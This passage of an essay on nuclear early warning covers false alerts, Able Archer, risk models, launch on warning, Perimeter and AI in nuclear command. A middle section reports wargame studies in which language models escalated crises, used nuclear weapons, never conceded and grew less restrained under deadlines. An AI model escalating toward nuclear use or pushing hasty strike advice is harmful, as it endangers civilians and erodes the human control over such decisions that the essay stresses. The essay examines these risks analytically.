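The June 1980 alert, which raised the readiness of missile crews as well as bomber crews, unintentionally tested whether an alert on one side would trigger one on the other. Pentagon officials said afterwards that there had been no discernible rise in Soviet readiness. But according to Borning, when reporters asked an assistant defence secretary, Thomas Ross, about the danger of escalating responses, he said he would "duck that question". Other officials could not rule out that another false alert would start a chain reaction.

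The Soviet Union may have noticed the alert and decided not to respond. It may also have missed the alert, which lasted only about three minutes and ended before any bombers took off, or responded in a way the United States could not detect. The case is good evidence against the idea that any American alert would provoke a visible Soviet one. But we can infer little from it about a crisis, when Soviet officers would have been watching more closely and fearing an attack.

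In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. According to the National Security Archive, it called the feared attack RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". A special KGB unit reportedly managed a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The model was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified.

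An article on Soviet military behaviour mentioned a Soviet method of comparing the world's military forces by computer, which supposedly gave "highly objective" results. The National Security Archive suggests that the article may have been describing a computer that, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, was in the Soviet Ministry of Defence. If these reports are accurate, the model combined a computer's advice with an aggressive doctrine. People had to choose what such a model measured and how much weight to give each factor. If they overestimated the threat, the model's results could reflect that error while appearing objective.

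In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that during the exercise the Soviet Union took the unusual steps of raising readiness across its forces, moving nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, suspending air traffic and flying many more reconnaissance missions than normal. Warsaw Pact countries put air defence brigades on alert, which the CIA dismissed at the time as a standard reaction to an exercise.

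How close this came to war is disputed. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence agencies debated until 1990 whether they had understood Soviet fears. Some analysts thought the Soviet Union was only "huffing and puffing". A board that advised the president on intelligence disagreed, and concluded in a secret 1990 report that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The National Security Archive published the report in 2015. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously considered an attack.

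The evidence that Soviet forces became more ready is stronger than the evidence that their leaders intended to use them. A harmless exercise on one side therefore seems to have led to real preparations on the other, as the loop requires. But the United States did not respond in turn. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, advised against reacting to the Warsaw Pact's activity, and the Soviet alert ended with the exercise.

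American agencies' failure to recognise the full extent of the Soviet preparations may also have helped prevent escalation. A faster system that merged all the reports and recommended a higher alert level could have given Soviet officers the evidence of an attack they were looking for. Better information could still have helped if it had led NATO to change or stop the exercise. The effect of a warning would have depended on how commanders had planned to respond to it.

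### Attempts to calculate the risk

Because there were so few cases to study, some researchers used mathematical models. Bereanu (1983), in *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System*, treated the two arsenals as one stockpile that could activate itself at random. His model accounted for the unpredictable behaviour of warning software and of changes in weapons. It implied that faster missiles, or missiles closer to their targets, could greatly increase the probability of war. Under some conditions, the probability reached 1.

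This is less dramatic than it sounds. For any risk that recurs every year:

**chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …**

Here p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of war is about 63% after a century and approaches 100% over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of war never exceeds about 2%. War is therefore certain in the long run only if governments fail to reduce the yearly risk fast enough. Bereanu also proposed a way to minimise the risk by cutting both arsenals, so he did not think disaster was inevitable. But he claimed to have proved that people could not go on living with nuclear weapons.

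Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that in a major crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless a country was prepared to launch on warning. Assuming a launch-on-warning policy, they used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

A simple formula shows how many alarms such a result requires. If severe false alarms occur at random:

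**chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−alarms per day × days of crisis)**

A 50% chance of a severe false alarm during a 30-day crisis requires such alarms to occur about every 43 days on average. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's false alerts led to a threat assessment conference only about every six months, which would give a chance of about 15%. A higher estimate requires assuming that some lesser alarms would look severe in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues explain that Wallace and colleagues made this assumption by counting a routine missile display conference as a sign of attack if officers had not yet resolved it. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has been able to check it.

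Linn Sennott, one of the three, also calculated how often two false alarms would overlap, so that each might seem to confirm the other. Her chapter is in Gromyko and Hellman's *Breakthrough* (1988), a book by Soviet and Western scholars. NORAD had held 1,152 conferences to evaluate possible threats between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. Sennott assumed that officers took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve each one. She used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in which an overlap is like a customer arriving while the only server is busy. Her results fit this formula:

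**years until an overlap ≈ 1 ÷ (alarms per year² × years needed to resolve one)**

With her figures, two alarms would overlap about once every seven years. Doubling the number of alarms makes overlaps four times as frequent, because there are twice as many alarms and each is twice as likely to coincide with another. Minor alarms could therefore be more dangerous together than they seem individually. If each alarm took one minute to resolve instead of 3.5, overlaps would occur about every 25 years. If each took six minutes, they would occur about every four.

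Sennott assumed that alarms were independent, and she noted that overlaps would be more frequent if alarms tended to cluster. Alarms did cluster in June 1980, when one chip produced false reports of both submarine missiles and land-based missiles. Her formula predicts about one overlap in the eight years of her data, but officers in a calm period would probably have dismissed both alarms. To estimate the risk of war from her result, she would have needed to know how likely officers were to believe two overlapping alarms in a crisis.

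The calculations are more useful for finding dangerous combinations of events than for predicting when a war will happen. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman defends such methods partly because they can reveal paths to nuclear war that people might otherwise overlook. But he acknowledges serious difficulties in transferring them from fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight to nuclear deterrence.

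### RAND's automated war game

Simulation was another way to study a war that nobody had fought. In April 1980 RAND, a research institute with close ties to the American military, began work on an automated war game for the Defense Department. Many American studies had treated nuclear war as a single all-or-nothing exchange, but the department wanted to examine longer and more varied conflicts.

Programs called Red and Blue played the Soviet Union and the United States. Another program represented all other countries, and a fourth calculated the results of military operations. Red and Blue used rules based on experts' knowledge to assess the situation, predict what might follow and choose a plan. People could take over at any point, but the programs could also play a whole war without them, so analysts could change one assumption and run the war again.

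The designers allowed the programs to make mistakes. Blue might act on late or incomplete intelligence, and the two sides might judge victory by different standards, so that both thought they were winning. This made the game useful for studying how misunderstandings develop. But whether Red escalated depended on the experts' beliefs about Soviet leaders, which the game could not test.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Emery, which found that heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suggested that the computer models did not sufficiently account for the non-material costs of war, and that human players showed more restraint when a game made them feel the weight of their decisions.

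### Simulated crises with language models

Rivera and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with language models, which learn from large amounts of text. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

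All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

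Newer models used nuclear weapons much more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached a given level.

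| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models also reacted to each other much as the critics had feared. Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, and threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

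Payne's game included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action. The opponent could not tell that the action was unintended. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to this rule, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. In both cases the model had already chosen an extreme step, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident at a lower level might have done less damage, which fits Bracken's view that errors are most dangerous when forces are already on high alert. But two cases are weak evidence. Each model played a side only 14 times, so Gemini's 7% in the last column represents a single war.

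A third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises, with real countries as the decision-makers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. The model most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons did so 1.9% of the time.

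Payne's models had many opportunities to use nuclear weapons in each game, which explains part of the difference. A 2% chance per turn would add up to about 28% over 16 turns, roughly the average length of his games, but that is still far below the rates he found. The presence of an opponent, the aim of winning and the choice of models may also have contributed.

### From a simulation to real advice

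These results do not establish that language models are more warlike than people. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but he did not have people play it. The most direct human comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study found that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shift when the scenario changes. The study included no nuclear options, so it does not show how models and experts would compare in a nuclear crisis.

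The models' answers are also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, with the options in a random order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Answers also varied with the country the model was advising, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. An escalation rate from one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would recommend in a real crisis. The instability is itself a reason for caution, because it makes a model hard to test.

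A real adviser could also ask for more information or suggest something that was not on a list, and a military would probably give it special training and instructions. It would advise a person instead of acting by itself. Rivera and colleagues considered this safer, but warned of what amounts to automation bias, which could effectively leave the model in charge.

Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to whether an aggressive doctrine makes computers more dangerous. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. It became less restrained when it was losing and time was running out. This suggests that a model that behaves well in an unhurried test may not do so under a military plan that demands a quick decision. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of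 the deadline from that of the scenario. A stronger test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline, and have people play it too.

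## Launch on warning

Launch on warning would put a president under the kind of deadline that Payne set for his models, because the retaliatory missiles have to leave their silos before the attacking warheads arrive. The critics of the 1980s thought this doctrine, more than any other, forced a country to trust its computers. Its defenders thought it could make a nuclear attack pointless, so nobody would ever have to launch on warning.

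### Why accurate missiles made it attractive

A silo protects a missile from everything except a very close nuclear explosion, and early missiles rarely landed close enough. Engineers measure accuracy as the radius of the circle in which half of a missile's warheads would land. According to Borning, this was about 1,400 m for an older Soviet missile and 350 m for a newer one, and American missiles had improved by a similar amount. A common approximation shows how much difference this made:

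**chance of destroying a silo = 1 − 0.5^((destructive radius ÷ accuracy)²)**

If a warhead destroys any silo within 500 m (an invented figure), one warhead from the older missile has about an 8% chance of destroying its target, and one from the newer missile has about a 76% chance. Two warheads from the newer missile, aimed at the same silo, have about a 94% chance.

The United States had also made its silos more attractive targets by putting three warheads on a Minuteman missile. A speaker interviewed by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, recalled that the charts of Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, showed the Soviet Union using two warheads to destroy three in each silo it attacked. The speaker objected that the charts left out some 600 American missiles on submarines.

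The Congressional Research Service (1981) discussed nine answers to the problem, including launch on warning. Most of the others required the United States to build something, such as shelters for the new MX missile, a defence against incoming missiles, or small submarines to carry the MX. Launch on warning could use existing missiles, satellites and computers.

### What the terms mean

The alternative to launch on warning is *riding out the attack*, which means retaliating only after the effects of the attack have confirmed it. A third term, *launch under attack*, causes most of the confusion. In records published by the National Security Archive (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning of an attack and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning.

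Other people used the term more narrowly. Borning found that some authors meant a launch after reports of an explosion, while others, including Garwin, meant a launch after several sensors had confirmed the attack. *Launch on warning* can also be ambiguous. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, understands the American military's use of the phrase to include a pre-emptive strike against an enemy who seems to be preparing for nuclear war.

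These differences allowed an official to deny that the United States had a policy of launch on warning while planning to launch under attack. The argument about computers depends on whether anyone has physical evidence of an explosion before the missiles leave.

### How little time is left to decide

Analysts at RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Garwin said a submarine's missile would probably take 10 to 15 minutes to reach the silos. The table combines these figures with Borning's and an assumed three minutes for computers to turn a satellite's signal into a warning.

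| Attack and evidence | Warning ready | Last moment for a decision | Warheads arrive | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, satellites only | 3 min | 23 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| Land-based missiles, confirmed by radar | 15 min | 23 min | 30 min | 8 min |
| Submarine missiles, satellites only | 3 min | 3–8 min | 10–15 min | 0–5 min |

The time in the last column has to cover everything from the officers' first look at their screens to the president's decision. Officers have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). If they wait for the radars, four or five minutes remain to find the president, explain the situation and get an answer.

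Estimates of these times varied widely. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, a manufacturer of aircraft and missiles, thought launch crews would need 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out the order, and that decoding and transmission would take another four. By that estimate, a president who waited for the radars would have no time left. Blair, the former launch officer, said the crews needed three minutes at most.

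Officials also disagreed about whether a president could act in the time available. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold a conference, send the order and launch some of the missiles. But in 1970 a panel reviewing the Pentagon thought perhaps no president could be sure of an attack until someone confirmed a nuclear explosion.

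A combined attack would be even harder to respond to. In 1981 the Pentagon studied a scenario in which 3.5 minutes passed between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the attacks on American command, control and communications (C3). No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order.

### The case for it

If the United States launched its missiles before Soviet warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos. A Soviet planner who expected this would have little reason to attack the silos. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, while he was an American delegate to arms control talks with the Soviet Union. Later, as defence secretary, he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the war plan as an interim measure until the missiles were less vulnerable.

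The argument holds even if the United States never intends to launch on warning, as long as the Soviet Union cannot rule it out. General Ellis of SAC testified that the option was useful because "the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used". In May 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that MX missiles in existing silos would be vulnerable only if the United States rode out an attack. When the senators asked whether that meant a move towards launch under attack, both refused to answer.

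It is less clear how much deterrence the United States gained by preparing to launch quickly, since some Soviet officials already assumed that it would. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on America, told an American official in 1969 that neither side would wait if warned of an attack. But Soviet officials presumably believed this because they knew about American missiles and satellites, so defenders of these preparations could reply that the capability itself was the deterrent.

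The RAND analysts wanted the United States to develop the technical ability to launch before an attack arrived, so that no enemy could assume the missiles would still be in their silos. But they opposed declaring the policy, and they did not think saving the land-based missiles was important enough to justify relying on such a decision. The Air Force later wanted to demonstrate the ability by firing a Minuteman from California in response to data from a warning satellite, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test.

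Defenders also had to show that the warnings would be reliable. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of a false alarm from any one system "negligible", and the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems infinitesimal. But in 1969 a White House analyst had reported that half of the initial detections by one type of radar were false, and that a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year.

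Another reply came from Martin Moore, an engineer who had written most of the software for a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they go off course. In a message printed in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), Moore pointed out that nobody could fully test that system either, yet he considered its risk acceptably low. He expected that some system, perhaps for launch on warning, would eventually have life-and-death authority over the whole planet, and he argued that if good engineers refused to work on it, worse ones would build it.

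Moore was right that untested systems are sometimes acceptable. But rockets do go off course, so engineers at Cape Canaveral occasionally see the event they designed their system for, while the designers of a warning system have never seen a nuclear attack. His argument about good engineers is also stronger for a system that a government has already decided to build than for one it might still reject.

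### Garwin's fifty missiles

Garwin made the most carefully designed proposal. If American submarines became vulnerable, the United States would prepare to launch about 50 Minuteman missiles as soon as several infrared satellites detected a massive attack. The missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight. He also discussed missiles that would take off armed but that a command could disarm, and missiles that nobody could disarm.

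Several features of this design limit the damage from a mistake. A small or accidental Soviet launch would not trigger it, which answers part of Herbert York's 1969 objection. According to Schaefer, York feared a mistaken response to such an attack as well as to a false alarm. If the satellites were wrong, controllers could leave the missiles unarmed, and the United States would still have the rest of its missiles.

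National leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way, because the response would be settled in advance. This would save time, but it would remove the decision Weizenbaum most wanted people to make, whether to retaliate at all.

Garwin's estimate of the risk from random signals is easy to reproduce for a code of 20 decimal digits, a length that fits his result. A thousand signals a minute is about 526 million a year, and each has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching the code. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is then about 5 in a trillion. The effect on the average life is roughly:

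**time lost per person ≈ yearly chance × (years left to live)² ÷ 2**

A person's chance of living to see such a war is the yearly chance times the years they have left, and the war would on average take away half of those years. If the war killed everyone and the average person had 40 years left, the expected loss would be about 0.13 seconds per person. This is close to Garwin's figure of less than 0.1 seconds, and it would fall below 0.1 if a little over a quarter of people survived.

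In this calculation, Garwin cautiously assumed a thousand stray signals a minute and a single code, although he expected fewer than one stray signal a year and his design required two codes.

Borning replied that the calculation covered only one cause of nuclear war. Suppose that mistaken satellite warnings led to a general nuclear war once in a thousand years on average, an invented rate. By the same formula, each person would lose about 0.8 years of life, nearly 200 million times as much as from random codes. A better code would not reduce this loss, because leaders who believed a false warning would send the correct code.

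Mistaken satellite warnings were a serious concern because Garwin's system would not wait for the radars, and something that looks like a missile in infrared might cause false warnings from several satellites at once. Borning also thought that Garwin had neglected the Soviet reaction. Soviet officers might retaliate because they would see 50 missiles coming towards them and could not know that the missiles were unarmed.

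Machines and people also failed in ways that the calculation left out. In January 1984 a Minuteman missile's guidance computer malfunctioned, and operators received a message that the missile was starting its launch sequence on its own. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes how security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk of launch, but someone had taken the danger seriously enough to prepare a procedure for it.

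Codes also depend on the people who manage them. Blair (2015) claimed that before 1977 launch crews had to set a panel to eight zeros to unlock their missiles, and that all the crews knew this code. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the code gave no protection against a crew that wanted to launch without permission, however unlikely a random match was.

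### Switching it on only in a crisis

Borning expected a country to activate launch on warning only during a crisis, and took this as an admission that nobody completely trusted the warning system. The country would begin to depend on a questionable system just when it most needed to be cautious.

A defender could reply that this restriction makes sense even with excellent computers. Almost every warning on a calm day is false, so leaving the option off sacrifices very little and prevents many possible mistakes. If serious crises take up 30 days in ten years, the option is off on more than 99% of days and on only when an attack is likely enough for it to have some value.

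This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it does not make the crisis itself safe. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, 85% of warnings during a severe crisis were still false. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, cautioned around 1970 that launch on warning could encourage either side to act too hastily in a crisis.

A government also probably could not fully disable the option. In 1962 the secretary of the air force told President Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once in their "normal alert status", could all be launched within thirty seconds. In calm periods a president could withhold permission to launch on warning, but the missiles, crews and communications would remain ready for it.

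### What the forces were ready to do

Blair testified to Congress that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". He thought they relied on it because military leaders had little confidence that the forces could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He considered the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not tolerant enough to justify depending on it so heavily.

Blair practised launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer from 1972 to 1974. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) also recalls a real emergency message that reached his underground launch centre in Montana around midnight. It ordered him and his crewmate to prepare to fire, so they took the keys and codes from their safe and strapped themselves into their chairs.

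Records declassified later support much of his testimony. An option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack entered the American nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979. During the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

Presidential directives were more cautious. Carter's Presidential Directive 59 called for prepared options to launch vulnerable missiles on warning, but it did not make launching them the policy. Reagan's directive on nuclear planning stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what it would do. The directive also required the military to be ready to launch bombers on warning, because commanders could recall them. Officials could therefore truthfully say that no president had committed the country to launch on warning, even though Blair was right that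 the forces were prepared for it.

If the Pentagon's 1981 study was right, a well-planned attack would probably destroy the command system before anyone could send the order to launch. A false alert would leave the system intact, so a mistaken launch order would be easier to carry out than one given in response to a real attack.

A contributor to the RISKS Digest (1990) objected to new launch-centre consoles that would shorten the procedure further by checking launch codes automatically, allowing missiles to leave within a couple of minutes. The contributor thought this would increase the risk of an accidental launch even without a false warning, since standing orders required crews to carry out a valid order immediately. The time saved could have given the president longer to decide, but only if the military had changed its procedures.

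### Officials who objected

Many of the objections that critics published in the 1980s had already appeared in secret government papers. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be called back, and considered it "essential" not to launch them because of a false warning. McNamara reportedly became furious when an Air Force general used launch on warning to justify buying early warning satellites. He said the United States would never adopt the policy while he and Kennedy were in office, even if the alternative was a force of 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

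Nitze took the vulnerability of the silos very seriously, but in 1970 he called launch on warning in an intense crisis "inexcusably dangerous". He also thought the United States might "be forced" into it, and the alternatives he saw were a first-strike capability or moving all the missiles to sea. His reasoning supports Borning's view that the pressure to launch on warning came from the decision to keep vulnerable missiles on land.

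A 1978 Pentagon study examined what launch on warning would require of a president. It concluded that he could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". He and his possible successors would all need to know the warning systems thoroughly. If communications with him failed, authority would have to pass at once to someone else who was properly briefed. The study accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a way to keep the missile force effective.

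In the autumn of 1979 Odom, the White House aide, recommended removing the new option from the war plan. He gave three reasons:

- The warning system was not good enough to establish that an attack on the missiles was under way.
- The option aimed largely at Soviet silos, which would be empty.
- If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second.

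Garwin supported the point about empty silos in his 1987 interview, arguing that if the Soviet Union attacked first, it would certainly have its remaining missiles ready to launch as soon as it detected retaliation. American missiles could therefore never arrive in time to destroy them. Launch on warning could still punish the Soviet Union, but it could do little to limit the damage to the United States.

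A few weeks after Odom's memo, the satellites and radars helped show that the alert of November 1979 was false, which complicates his point about the warning system. But sensors good enough to expose a false alarm may still be too unreliable to justify a launch, because one mistaken launch could be fatal. Odom's recommendation probably got no further than his superior, Brzezinski.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuit

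In 1984 a federal district court dismissed Clifford Johnson's lawsuit over launch on warning. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued the appeal before the Ninth Circuit on 10 July 1985. The complaint defined launch on warning as any procedures that allowed a retaliatory launch in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

Johnson made two constitutional claims. The first was that only Congress may declare war, so a peacetime launch on a mistaken warning would start a war that Congress had not approved. The second was that the president may not give away his power to command the armed forces, and launch on warning would give it to a computer. When a judge asked whether Congress could fix these problems by approving the policy, Brisson answered that approval would settle only the first.

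Johnson asked the court only to declare the policy unconstitutional, not to order the system dismantled. He based his case on public statements and did not intend to call military witnesses to testify about their actual orders. He objected only to retaliatory missiles, not to missile defences.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, did not defend the policy on its merits. He told the judges that the issue was whether a court should decide, not whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that black Americans could not be citizens. He argued that the Constitution gave military and diplomatic matters to Congress and the president, and that Congress was paying for whatever systems the military was acquiring.

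The judges were sceptical of both sides. When Penrose suggested that a nuclear launch might count as limited military action because it would be limited in time, one judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". A judge also doubted that paying for a system amounted to approving its use. But the judges pressed Brisson on whether the policy existed, and one thought that the ability to respond quickly might strongly deter an attack.

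The district court had ruled that the suit raised political questions outside its competence. The Los Angeles Times reported that the appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason, that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions about a policy nobody had shown to be official. The judges did not know that the secret war plan had included an option to launch under attack for six years. Knowing this might not have changed the result, because the option did not commit the government to using it.

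By early 1987 another suit was under way. Borning describes it as claiming that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that the short times involved would pass the president's powers to subordinates. In 1988 Judge Beezer wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion on a California resident's challenge to launch on warning. No court ever ruled the policy unconstitutional.

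### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had stronger reasons than the United States to consider launch on warning. More of its weapons were on land, and in 1983 NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to Borning, these could reach Soviet targets within 12 minutes and land within about 30 m of them, though experts disagreed about whether they could reach Moscow. Soviet officials threatened to adopt launch on warning in response, but Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov denied in March 1983 that they were doing so. Specialists still disagree about whether the Soviet Union had such a policy. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet strategy, but Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that it did not exist.

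Soviet leaders also prepared for the possibility that an attack would kill them or cut them off. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was designed to order retaliation afterwards. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe a machine that would fire the Soviet arsenal by itself. Blair, who brought it to wide attention in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it, described a system that kept people in the final step:

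1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If there have been explosions and communication has failed, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

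The journalist David Hoffman found that Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. Most of this account comes from former insiders, and few outsiders have seen documents that could confirm it. The evidence suggests that the steps before the decision were extensively automated, but that people made the decision itself. Officers who had lost contact with all their superiors, and whose equipment indicated nuclear explosions, would have had very little information with which to disagree.

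Perimeter is evidence against the view that automation always makes a doctrine more aggressive. A leader who trusted it could wait after an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Yarynich defended it for this reason. It supports riding out the attack, because it requires explosions before anyone fires. Its main danger is that a nuclear accident or a single explosion could coincide with a failure of communications during a crisis. Soviet secrecy also removed much of its deterrent value, since the system could not deter an enemy that did not know about it.

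The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with President Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Neither statement shows how automated the system is now.

### Postures and plans today

The United States still keeps missiles in silos on high alert. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the country could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, much as Reagan's directive had said four decades earlier. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and President Obama criticised this posture as dangerous, but neither changed it in office. *Launch Under Attack*, from War on the Rocks, argues that the option adds nothing to deterrence and notes that three former heads of US Strategic Command have urged the government to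 drop it.

Russia's official nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The revision also covers a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the Russian border, so more kinds of warning could lead to a nuclear decision. Many of these weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and sensors cannot distinguish between the two.

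China is moving towards launch on warning. For decades it kept most of its warheads separate from their missiles and expected to retaliate after an attack. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and was developing an "early warning counterstrike", its term for a launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. Chinese satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. These are American assessments, and China says it would never use nuclear weapons first. But silos give China the same reason to launch early that they gave the United States in the 1970s.

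American plans for AI concentrate on sensing and advice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could help commanders handle growing amounts of data and decide faster, but that a person must always make the decision. Much less is known publicly about Russian and Chinese plans for AI in nuclear warning. Horowitz argues that militaries are unlikely to automate early warning completely. This is consistent with what American officials have said, but his argument does not cover programs that only filter or interpret the warning.

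Faster computing would give leaders few minutes beyond those in the table, because most of the time goes to the missiles' flight, the wait for radar and the transmission of orders. AI could make a larger difference if it led leaders to trust satellite warnings without waiting for radar. They would then have about 20 minutes to decide instead of 8, but would lose the independent check that Borning considered so important.

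Outsiders have little way to judge how well such a system would work. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of American rules for testing nuclear command, reports that the military regularly tests its communications and simulates Minuteman launches but keeps the performance figures secret. Those rules lack adequate measures of AI's reliability, and it is unclear how the military would assess it.

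## Plans for deep attack and limited nuclear war

Under launch on warning, the computers would have done most of their work within half an hour. Two other American doctrines of the early 1980s, both of which critics called aggressive, would have relied on computers through days or weeks of fighting. AirLand Battle was the Army's doctrine for attacking far behind the enemy's front line. The countervailing strategy called for forces that could fight a limited or prolonged nuclear war.

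### The Army's new doctrine

The Army adopted AirLand Battle in August 1982, in the field manual *Operations*. Skinner (1988), in *Airland Battle Doctrine*, traces it to dissatisfaction with the 1976 manual, which concentrated on stopping a Soviet attack at the front line. Critics in the Army thought this could achieve a draw at best. The 1976 manual also neglected how Soviet commanders organised their forces. They typically held back between a third and a half of their troops as a "second echelon" with a mission assigned in advance, so an army that stopped the first wave would soon have to face another.

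The new manual told commanders to attack the later waves before they arrived, at distances of up to 72 hours' movement from the front, or roughly 75 to 150 miles. The Army listed four principles, and each increased the demands on C3. The last column is inferred from these principles, not taken from the manual.

| Principle | Meaning | What commanders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Set the terms of the battle by acting | Early knowledge of the enemy's plans |
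| Depth | Use the whole extent of time, space and resources | Sensors and weapons that reach far behind the front |
| Agility | Act faster than the enemy | Quick analysis and quick orders |
| Synchronization | Combine all efforts so that none is wasted | Links between ground, air, artillery and supply units |

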